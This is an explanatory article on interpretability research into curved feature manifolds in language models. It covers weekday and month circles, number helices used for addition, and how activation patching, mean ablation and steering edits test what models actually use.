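# Causal interventions on curved feature manifolds in neural networks

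## What curved features are and what an intervention can show

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, try to find out what those numbers represent. In a causal intervention, a researcher overwrites part of the internal state during a run, lets the computation continue, and compares the result with that of an unedited run. For many quantities, a natural edit is to move the state along a straight line. For others, such as weekdays, months and the values of numbers, the model's states lie along a curve, and the shape of the curve affects what an edit does.

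A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector per token position, called the activation at that layer and position. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. Given the text "Two days from Monday is", a model that can do the sum gives "Wednesday" the highest logit.

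### Features as directions

A feature, in the broad sense, is any property of the input that researchers can read from an activation or change by editing one. Most work on features starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. The intuition comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector to a masculine word's vector roughly gives the vector for its feminine counterpart. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularising the term, and count 447 new papers that used it in 2025. Where the hypothesis holds, researchers can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, and change it by adding or subtracting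 some of that direction.

Some people state the linear representation hypothesis more strongly than others. The strong version is that all features are directions, which a single counterexample would refute. The weak version is only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nothing can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of those features. They propose specifying the model, the location in it, the feature and the dataset, then testing whether a linear map plus a constant predicts the feature from the activation within a stated error. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

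In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of research notes, Chris Olah separated two claims that the slogan had combined. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense as its vector grows longer. Olah thinks the linear behaviour matters much more, and it allows features to have two or more dimensions. It still constrains them, because if length represents intensity, a change in meaning has to be a change in angle.

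### Seven days on a circle

We can number the days from Monday (k = 0) to Sunday (k = 6) and place day k on a circle of radius 1 at the angle 2πk/7.

| Day | k | Angle | cos(2πk/7) | sin(2πk/7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
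| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

All seven points lie on a curve in one flat plane. Two fixed directions u and v span that plane inside an activation with thousands of entries, and day k contributes cos(2πk/7)·u + sin(2πk/7)·v. No single vector in the plane represents "one day later", because the step from each day to the next points in a different direction. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points nearly the opposite way. Every step has the same length and turns by 51.4° from the one before, so the seven steps of a week add up to zero.

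A single direction also does not tell the days apart by position. The cosine alone gives Tuesday the same value as Sunday, Wednesday the same as Saturday, and Thursday the same as Friday. A single direction is enough, however, to identify Tuesday, because the dot product with Tuesday's own vector is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for its two neighbours and lower for the rest. The result of the test that Lee and colleagues propose therefore depends on how the feature is defined, even on the same circle. A linear map recovers the feature exactly if it is the pair (cosine, sine), but no linear map of this plane recovers the count k from 0 to 6.

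In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of this kind in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and in the larger Mistral 7B, with weekdays and months arranged in their proper order. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude might be reducible, because knowing one need not help predict the other. On a circle, by contrast, the cosine determines the sine except for its sign. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. They also found an intensity direction along which the circle's radius changes, making the whole shape closer to a cone, as one would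 expect from Olah's rule that length represents intensity.

Other quantities lie on helices or open arcs. A helix combines a line with one or more circles, so 12 and 22 can have the same angle on a circle of period ten but different positions along the line. An open arc is a curve with two ends. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes an arc in language model activations along which the inferred mean of a distribution changes.

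### Why a picture is not enough

Researchers usually see such a circle by projecting activations onto two directions, often with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The picture shows that activations differ from day to day in an orderly way, but not whether later layers use that order. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, from input to activation, from its use, from activation to output. A probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from activations, can only test formation.

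A model can have the weekday circle without being able to do weekday arithmetic. GPT-2 has the circle, but when Engels and colleagues gave it 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 right, and guessing among the seven days would get 7 on average. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 may well use its circle for something else.

In other cases the information has no visible effect even on a task where it seems relevant. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers that process balanced brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth from the models, even on sequences unlike the training data, but removing the subspaces the probes had identified barely changed the models' behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the difference between what a probe can read and what affects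 behaviour, using a true/false probe on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It breaks the activations into many separate directions and removes some of them. Removing directions that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, editing some middle-layer positions changed the answer even though probes could recover little of the count there. So failing to find a clear picture of a feature is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

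For these reasons, researchers change the activation and watch the output. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a simple example. Goodfire's researchers trained a model to predict the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley, and saw that the activations for different car positions formed a string. When they fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved an activation along it, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. This is evidence that the model uses the string to make its prediction, which a plot of the activations alone could not show.

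### Four tools

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another run, or with one that the researcher has constructed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In a weekday example, the clean run takes "Two days from Monday is", and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run takes "Two days from Thursday is", for which the right answer is Saturday. The patched run takes the Thursday text again, but at one layer the researcher replaces the activation on "Thursday" with the stored activation for "Monday". If the answer changes from Saturday to Wednesday, the patched activation contained information about the day, and later layers used it. Because the two texts differ only in the day, the experiment gives no information about the parts of the model that handle "two".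 Zhang and Nanda prefer such word swaps to corrupting the text with random noise, which can push later layers into states that ordinary text does not produce. A patch may also cover only some directions of the activation. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy just the part that encodes one variable and check whether the output matches a causal model's prediction.

Mean ablation replaces part of an activation with its average over the task. Averaging the activation on the day word over all 49 weekday questions keeps what the questions share and removes the information about which day it was. On an ideal circle, the average of the seven points is the centre, so the edit also moves the activation off the curve. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider averages slightly more principled than zeros, but recommend patching in activations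 from a second text over either, partly because this tends to keep the model closer to its ordinary states.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to an activation. It is often the difference between two centroids, where a centroid is the average activation over inputs that share one value. For example, a Monday-to-Tuesday vector is the average activation on the day word over all Tuesday prompts minus the same average over all Monday prompts. Adding this vector to a Monday activation should make the model answer as if the text had said Tuesday, and a researcher can scale the vector to strengthen or weaken the effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) names the linear representation hypothesis as the basis of the method. The table above gives a reason to doubt that the same vector would turn Thursday into Friday.

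To measure what an edit did, researchers often use the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores of two answers. In the weekday experiment it is the logit of "Wednesday" minus the logit of "Saturday". Its exponential is the ratio of the two probabilities: *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) works through an average difference of about 3.5 on a task with names, which means odds of about 33 to 1. Zhang and Nanda rescale the measure so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean one:

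(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The score is then 6/8, or 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric more than the alternatives but warn that it can give a false positive. If a patch damaged the model so that all seven days had equal logits, the difference would be 0 and the score 0.5, even though the patch supplied no information about Monday. They advise looking at the separate logits too. Some studies use "logit difference" for a different quantity, the change in one answer's score after a patch.

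### What a successful edit supports

An edited part of an activation is sufficient for an output if supplying it produces the output when the rest of the activation lacks the relevant information. It is necessary if removing it breaks an output that the model otherwise gives. Neither implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with simple logic gates. Suppose a model represents the day both on a circle and in another subspace, and either copy is enough for the right answer. Restoring the circle in an activation that has lost all information about the day brings the answer back, but erasing the circle from an intact activation does not change the answer, so the circle is sufficient but not necessary. If later layers instead need both copies, erasing the circle breaks the answer and restoring it alone does not bring the answer back, so the circle is necessary but not sufficient.

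Some components of language models do act as backups, taking over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation can make an important part look minor. With this problem in mind, Engels and colleagues used a linear probe to locate the circle, wrote a new day onto it, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. This tests whether the circle is sufficient, but not whether the model needs it when the rest of the activation is intact. Findings about either sufficiency or necessity hold only for the kind of text on which researchers tested them.

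A much stronger claim is that the model computes by moving along the curve. For "two days from Monday", some later part of the network would have to rotate Monday's angle by twice 51.4°. Swapping one day's point for another cannot establish this, because a model that had memorised all 49 answers and used the seven points only as labels would respond to every swap just as a model that rotates the angle would. Better evidence would come from writing in points that belong to no day and seeing whether the output follows the angle, or from finding the part of the network that performs the rotation. Engels and colleagues left open whether models use these representations in ways that require them to be non-linear.

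To edit a curved feature, a researcher first chooses where to write, which means a layer, a token position and a subspace. The layer matters because *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) finds orderly, readable geometry at every layer but different sensitivities to intervention in early and late ones. The researcher also chooses what value to write, which can be a copy from another run, an average, or a constructed point such as a row of the table above. If the activation is to change gradually, the researcher must also choose a path. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two routes between pairs of days such as Tuesday and Friday, with 50 intervention points on each. On the ideal circle, the curved route passes through Wednesday and Thursday. The straight route cuts across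 the inside, and its midpoint is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, close to the point that mean ablation writes to erase the day.

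## Setting a new angle on the circle of weekdays or months

The simplest edit to a curved feature moves an activation from one known value to another. Engels and colleagues did this for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A researcher can calculate the new angle from the label of the new day or month alone, so the edit doesn't need an activation from a second run.

### Finding the circle

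A weekday question such as "Two days from Monday is" has a starting day (Monday), a duration (two days) and an answer (Wednesday). Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days give 49 questions, and twelve starting months and durations of one to twelve months give 144. For every question, Engels and colleagues recorded the activation on the starting day's token at a given layer. In Mistral, this activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

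With only 49 vectors of that length, a linear map can fit almost any target, including a circle that isn't there. The first step was therefore to reduce each activation to its five largest principal components. Let W be the matrix whose rows are those five directions, so that Wx is a list of five numbers for an activation x. The second step was to train a linear probe P, a matrix with two rows and five columns, that turns the five numbers into a point in a plane. For starting day k the target is that day's point on the circle of radius 1:

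circle(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Training minimises the squared distance between the probe's outputs and these targets, added up over all the questions. For months, 12 replaces 7.

A good fit is weak evidence that the model has a circle. Suppose the model gave each day a separate direction, at right angles to the others, so that Monday was no closer to Tuesday than to Friday. A linear map could still place those seven points on a ring in calendar order, or in any other order. The circle also appears at many layers in the top two principal components, which is better evidence because those components don't depend on the weekday labels. If the seven points were equally distant, their variation would be spread evenly over six dimensions, so no plane would hold more than a third of it.

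### Writing in another day

The edited activation starts from x̄, the average activation on the day token over all the questions. The edit then adds a vector that puts the probe's reading on the new day, k′. Engels and colleagues print the formula as

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(k′) − x̄)

Here P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which finds the smallest set of five numbers that the probe would map to a given point, and Wᵀ turns those five numbers back into a full-length vector. As printed, the bracket has no value, because it subtracts a vector of thousands of numbers from a vector of two. A consistent version subtracts the probe's reading of the average:

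x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(k′) − P W x̄)

We can check this by applying the probe to the result. W Wᵀ and P P⁺ are both the identity, so the reading is P W x̄ + circle(k′) − P W x̄ = circle(k′). If the probe fits well, P W x̄ is close to zero because the seven points of the circle average to its centre, so the edit is nearly x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ circle(k′). The model then finishes its forward pass from the edited activation.

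Everything outside the circle's plane now has its average value, so the activation contains no backup copy of the original day. The day token also carries traces of the duration, because "two" comes earlier in the sentence, and the averaging removes those too. This does little harm if the model can still get the duration from the token for "two".

The edited activation doesn't depend on the original day, so turning Monday into Friday writes the same vector as turning Tuesday into Friday. Engels and colleagues tried all six other days on each of the 49 weekday questions, for 294 edits, and all eleven other months on each of the 144 month questions, for 1,584. They describe the alternatives as other durations, but their formula changes the starting day. For a given duration and new day, the six edited runs can differ only through information about the original day that had already reached later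 tokens. The 294 edits therefore amount to little more than 49 distinct runs, and the error bars, which use the full count, are probably too narrow.

### The same edit as a rotation

A researcher can also turn the point that is already there. Let (a, b) be the probe's reading of an activation. Turning it through an angle θ gives

a′ = a cos θ − b sin θ

b′ = a sin θ + b cos θ

The four coefficients make up the rotation matrix R(θ). To move forward by s days, θ is 2πs/7, and to move forward by s months it is 2πs/12. If the rest of the activation is to stay as it was, the edit is

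x* = x + Wᵀ P⁺ (R(θ) − I) P W x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For the averaged version, R(θ) P W x takes the place of circle(k′) in the earlier formula.

For the prompt "Two days from Monday is", an intervention that turns Monday into Friday uses θ = 205.7°, because Friday is four days later. The rotation moves Monday's reading from (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ) = (−0.90, −0.43), which is Friday's row in the table of the seven days. The duration is still two, so a model that adds correctly should now answer "Sunday" instead of "Wednesday".

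The same matrix works from any starting day. It takes Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97), to Sunday, at (0.62, −0.78), which is also four days later. Adding the fixed vector from Monday to Friday, (−1.90, −0.43), to Wednesday would give (−2.12, 0.54). That point is more than twice as far from the centre as any day, and its angle is closest to Thursday's.

Setting a point and rotating one give the same result on an ideal circle but can differ on real activations. A rotation keeps the radius and any small deviation from the day's exact angle, while setting the point discards both. Real rings are also slightly uneven. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, instead of the 51.4° of a perfect ring, so a 51.4° rotation in that plane would often miss the next day slightly. The trained probe reduces this problem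 because its targets are evenly spaced and it can stretch the plane to fit them.

Edits of this kind don't make the model better at addition. In the question-by-question results of Engels and colleagues, Mistral correctly answers that two days from Friday is Sunday, but Llama 3 8B answers "Wednesday". Llama also answers "Wednesday" for two days from Monday, which is correct. A perfect edit from Monday to Friday should therefore leave Llama's top answer unchanged, but would count as a failure if scored against the correct answer, Sunday. It is fairer to compare the edited model's answer with the one the unedited model gives when the prompt contains the new day or month.

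### What the edits did

The models differ in how well they do the tasks without edits. Engels and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the possible days or months.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

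Sixteen of Mistral's 18 weekday errors are on durations of five days or more, including all seven questions about "seven days". Of Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers, 18 are "Tuesday" or "Thursday". Both models also fail at the same arithmetic written in symbols, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so whatever they do with calendar words does not carry over to that notation. Llama's months are the cleanest case for an intervention, because Llama almost always answers correctly when given the text that an edit imitates.

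Engels and colleagues scored the edits by the average logit difference, here the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day. A successful edit makes this difference negative. An edit that only erased the original day would average about zero, because over the full set of swaps each answer appears equally often as the original and as the new one, so the differences would cancel. A clearly negative average therefore means that the edit supplied the new day as well as removing the old one.

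The experiment compared the circle edit with three others at the same layer. One replaced the whole activation with the activation from a run on the new day, another replaced only the five principal components, and the last replaced the whole activation with the average. In early layers, the circle edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with the one from the new day, even though it supplies only two numbers and sets everything else to its average. In some cases it did better than copying all five components, probably because copying them leaves the other directions in place, and those may still carry the original day.

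The result was clearest for weekdays, possibly in part because they are farther apart. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring weekdays are 0.87 apart and neighbouring months only 0.52, so an error of the same size matters more for months. Engels and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The effect falls off at around layers 15 to 17. To find out why, Engels and colleagues patched individual components of the network on 40 pairs of questions, half of which differed in the starting day and half in the duration. They found that feed-forward layers, which work on each token position separately, first process the day and the duration at their own tokens. A few attention heads, which move information between positions, then copy the results to the last token, where further feed-forward layers compute the answer. By then, changing the day at its original position is too late to affect the answer.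 Replacing the whole activation there would be too late as well, so the fall-off doesn't mean that the circle has disappeared from the day token or that the model has stopped using the day.

### Points that belong to no day

Swapping days tests only seven points in the plane. Engels and colleagues also tested a grid of points at layer 5 of Mistral. They replaced circle(k′) with (r cos θ, r sin θ), varied the radius r from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and the angle θ in 100 steps of 3.6°, and recorded which answer had the highest logit at each of the 2,100 settings. They repeated this for several durations.

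The model's top answer followed the angle, which rules out two simpler explanations of the swaps. If the intervention worked only at the exact points the model produces on ordinary text, the answers would be unrelated to the angle across most of the grid. If the model used only one direction in the plane to determine the day, the answer would change in parallel bands, and two points on opposite sides of the circle could fall in the same band. Engels and colleagues conclude that Mistral uses the plane as one two-dimensional representation, with the day encoded in the angle.

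The grid shows less about what happens between days. Engels and colleagues recorded only the top answer at each point, so a gradual shift in probability from Tuesday's answer to Wednesday's would produce the same map as an abrupt switch halfway.

### A plane found without weekday labels

The probe learned to find a circle from the weekday labels, on the same questions that the edits then used. Since one might object to this, Engels and colleagues tried a plane from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They trained one with 65,536 dictionary vectors for layer 8 of Mistral, on over a billion tokens of general text and instructions. Covering a curved feature takes several dictionary vectors, which should point in similar directions. The researchers therefore linked each vector to its two nearest neighbours,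 dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a candidate feature.

This gave about 2,700 groups, and they inspected roughly 2,000 by eye. In one group the weekdays formed a circle, and in another the months did. They saw no other obviously interesting multi-dimensional features, which suggests either that such features are rare or that the method misses them. Both circles also contained related words, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

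When Engels and colleagues projected the activations from the weekday questions onto this plane, the days again formed a clear circle. Using the plane for the edit at layer 8 gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the trained probe. These correspond to typical odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the new day's answer. The probe did better at layer 8, as expected, since it was fitted to these questions.

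The order reversed when they used the two layer-8 planes at layer 6 without refitting. The autoencoder's plane gave −2.32 and the probe's gave 0.029. An edit that erased the day without replacing it would produce a value that close to zero. The trained probe seems to have relied on details of layer 8 that layer 6 doesn't share, while the autoencoder found directions that work at both. This makes it much less likely that the circle is a product of the probe's training, although a person still had to pick the weekday group out of thousands.

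### Why seven labels would pass the same test

These experiments show that the position in the plane is enough to determine which day the model takes the question to be about. In their ICLR summary, Engels and colleagues call the circle causal, which is right for the identity of the day. They go further in their abstract and present circular features as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The edits don't establish this, because a network that had memorised the answers and used the seven points only as labels would also pass these tests.

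Such a network might take the reading in the plane, compute its dot product with each day's point, and pick the day with the highest score. It would then look up the answer in a 49-entry table, with one entry for each combination of day and duration. If we set the angle to Friday's, Friday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so the network picks Friday, finds the entry for Friday and two days, and answers "Sunday". The circle edit would work as well on this network as on one that adds angles.

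The grid of radii and angles does not distinguish the two networks either. Suppose we write in a point at 30°, between Monday at 0° and Tuesday at 51.4°, with a duration of two days. The network with the table scores Monday 0.87 and Tuesday 0.93, so it picks Tuesday and answers "Thursday". The network that adds angles rotates 30° by 102.9° to 132.9°, which is nearest to Thursday at 154.3°, so it also answers "Thursday". Doubling the radius doubles every score but changes neither answer, and a duration of three days moves both answers one day later. The same test would also be passed by a third network that converts the day to a number, adds the duration in ordinary base ten, and converts the sum back to a day.

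The network with the table would work equally well if the days went round the ring alphabetically, so it cannot explain why they are in calendar order. But that order could come from the training text even if the model doesn't need it for arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues point to recent work in which similar geometry arises from statistical regularities in the data.

They also offer direct evidence that weekday activations behave like separate points. Their study covers Mistral 7B and extends the work to Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL, though with a different edit. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven weekday centroids and moved the activation around it in equal steps at layer 2. In Llama, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The same steps at layer 28, close to the output, had a smoother effect.

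Gupta and colleagues then measured how strongly a tiny change to the layer-2 activation affected layer 28, at points across the surrounding plane. They used the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of rates of change of every output number with respect to every input number. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and stayed low along a spoke running inwards and outwards from each one. This agrees with the grid in Mistral, where the answer depended on the angle. Moving along a spoke changes the radius but keeps the day, while moving to the next spoke crosses a region where small changes have a large effect on layer 28.

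The staircase might appear only because there are seven possible answers. To check this, Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Weekday names received 2.1% of the next-token probability after these sentences, compared with 73.9% after an arithmetic question. They also removed all the weekday words from the output and measured again. The pattern weakened but remained, so the limited set of answers explains only part of it.

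This makes the seven-label reading more plausible for the early layers. Later layers could still use rotation, since the network could first map the angle to the nearest day and then rotate that day's angle by the duration. To distinguish a table from a rotation, we need evidence from the layers that combine the day with the duration, and the circle edit acts before those layers.

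## Editing numbers on a helix

Researchers have traced how models combine two inputs in more detail for ordinary addition than for weekdays. Numbers need a more complex shape than a single circle, because a model has to tell 37 apart from both 38 and 47. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed that language models place numbers on a generalized helix and add them by rotating it. They tested GPT-J (a six-billion-parameter model from 2021), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They did most of their detailed analysis on GPT-J because its feed-forward layers have a simple form.

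### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark first recorded GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component also rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. At 100 it jumped, so they kept to one- and two-digit numbers. Their formula includes both the line and the waves:

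helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine numbers that depend only on the value a, and the matrix C turns them into a full-length activation. With one period this would be an ordinary helix, but B(a) has four periods, which give four circles that share one line. For whole numbers, sin(2πa/2) is zero, so the period-2 "circle" is two opposite points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

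Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. The peak at period 2 disappears if the transform covers 361 numbers instead of 360, though later tests suggested that the model uses this period. They included period 100 partly because its wave was large and partly because people count in base ten.

To find C, they reduced the activations on the first number's token to 100 principal components and used linear regression to predict those components from B(a). This regression predicts the activation from the value, the reverse of the weekday probe, and is harder to overfit because the nine functions have to reproduce the activation itself.

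### Changing 37 to 42

A number n has phase 2πn/T, or 360° × n/T, on a circle of period T. Editing 37 to 42 changes the parts of the helix as follows.

| Part | 37 | 42 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 37 | 42 | +5 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 144° | 144° | none |
| Period 10 | 252° | 72° | 180° |
| Period 100 | 133.2° | 151.2° | 18° |

Across the nine functions, B(42) − B(37) is [5, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0.62, 1.90, −0.19, −0.25]. A researcher could multiply this list by C and add the result to the activation for 37, which would keep everything the helix doesn't describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead replaced the whole activation with the fitted point for the new number. This loses anything the formula misses, so the test is stricter.

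As with weekdays, the list depends on the starting point: from 38 to 43 its second entry is −2 instead of 2.

### How well the fitted points worked

Suppose the clean prompt is "42+15=" and the corrupted prompt is "37+15=". Kantamneni and Tegmark would run the corrupted prompt, write helix(42) onto the token "37", and measure how much the logit of "57" rises. They call this rise the logit difference and averaged it over 100 pairs of prompts, all of which the model answers correctly.

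They compared the helix with the real activation for the clean number, the circles alone, the first nine principal components of the real activation, and a ninth-degree polynomial in *a*. The table gives each method's result at its best layer.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
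| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the gain from the real activation. If the right answer's logit rises by 7.21 and another answer's logit stays the same, the odds of the right answer over the other increase by a factor of about 1,350. We can't infer from this measure how often the right answer ranked first, since other answers' logits may have risen too.

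The circles alone do almost as well as the full helix. The period-100 circle already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own angle, and its sine direction partly overlaps with the direction of the linear term, so adding the linear term helps little. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the circles than for the linear term.

Several controls make it unlikely that the formula works only because it is flexible. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in points for the other 20%, and the helix still did better than principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect. The method also worked on the second number's token, and on the first number's token in Pythia and Llama.

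These tests concern whether the helix is sufficient for addition. Another experiment tested whether it is necessary by removing the helix's directions from GPT-J's activations and leaving the rest in place. This damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation, so GPT-J doesn't seem to have a usable copy of the number elsewhere on that token.

The helix is a less complete description for other tasks. It performs worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Even the polynomial does as well as the helix on integer division, perhaps because the answer depends mainly on the rough size of a and very little on its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number activations probably contain further structure that these tasks use.

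### Addition as rotation

The changes in the table for 37 and 42 are also the phases of the number 5, which sits at 180°, 0°, 180° and 18° on the four circles. Rotating 37 by the phases of 5 therefore gives 42. In general, a model can add a and b by adding their phases on every circle. With w = 2π/T, the standard identities for the sum of two angles are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

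sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The model then has to turn the new phase into a score for each possible answer c. The same kind of identity gives

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is largest when c equals a + b. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each answer, a layer of fixed weights can do this last step. The first two identities are harder to implement because they multiply a quantity from a by a quantity from b, which a linear layer can't do.

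If we give all four circles equal weight and add up their scores for 37 + 5, the answer 42 scores 4, while 32 and 52 score 3.81, 43 scores 1.12 and 47 scores −0.05. The short-period circles clearly separate 42 from its neighbours, but only the period-100 circle separates it from 52. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failures to carry a ten explained the answers that were 10 too low, and found no evidence that they did.

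A line alone would make addition much less reliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations (R² = 0.997) and added numbers by their positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. Neighbouring numbers are close together on the line, so a small error can change the answer. The period-2 circle helps separate them by placing them at opposite points.

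### Where the Clock came from, and its rival

The rotation method is known as the Clock algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*) found it in a one-layer transformer trained only to add modulo 113, where sums return to 0 at 113. The network used five frequencies. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the nearest wrong one, which scores 0.9985. Different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency, so the right answer stands out when the network adds the five scores.

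The network was small enough for Nanda and colleagues to check the weights directly. They found ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that the output layer reads from the feed-forward layer. The activity along these directions closely matched the sines and cosines of a + b. Keeping only those ten directions halved the network's loss, its measure of error. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) ran two similar tests on models trained on synthetic modular arithmetic in several languages, and also found a small set of Fourier components that was both sufficient and necessary.

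Rotation can also perform multiplication if the numbers are arranged around the circle in a different order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies transformers that multiply modulo a prime. Earlier analyses had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies in them, but the pattern becomes simple when the numbers are ordered by discrete logarithm, the power of a fixed base that gives each number. For example, modulo 7 with base 3, the logarithm of 2 is 2 and that of 4 is 4. Their sum is 6, and 3⁶ leaves remainder 1, as does 2 × 4. An edit that assumed the numbers were in their ordinary order would miss this circle.

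Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the Clock its name and found a rival that some one-layer networks use instead. The Pizza algorithm begins by adding the two points as vectors, which requires no multiplication:

(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) = 2 cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

Here α and β are the phases of the two numbers. The result points along the average of the two phases, so the network still has to double the angle. On the period-10 circle, 37 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Their average is 216°, and doubling it gives 432°, or 72°, which is the phase of 42. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite later work in which feed-forward layers double the angle by a form of numerical integration.

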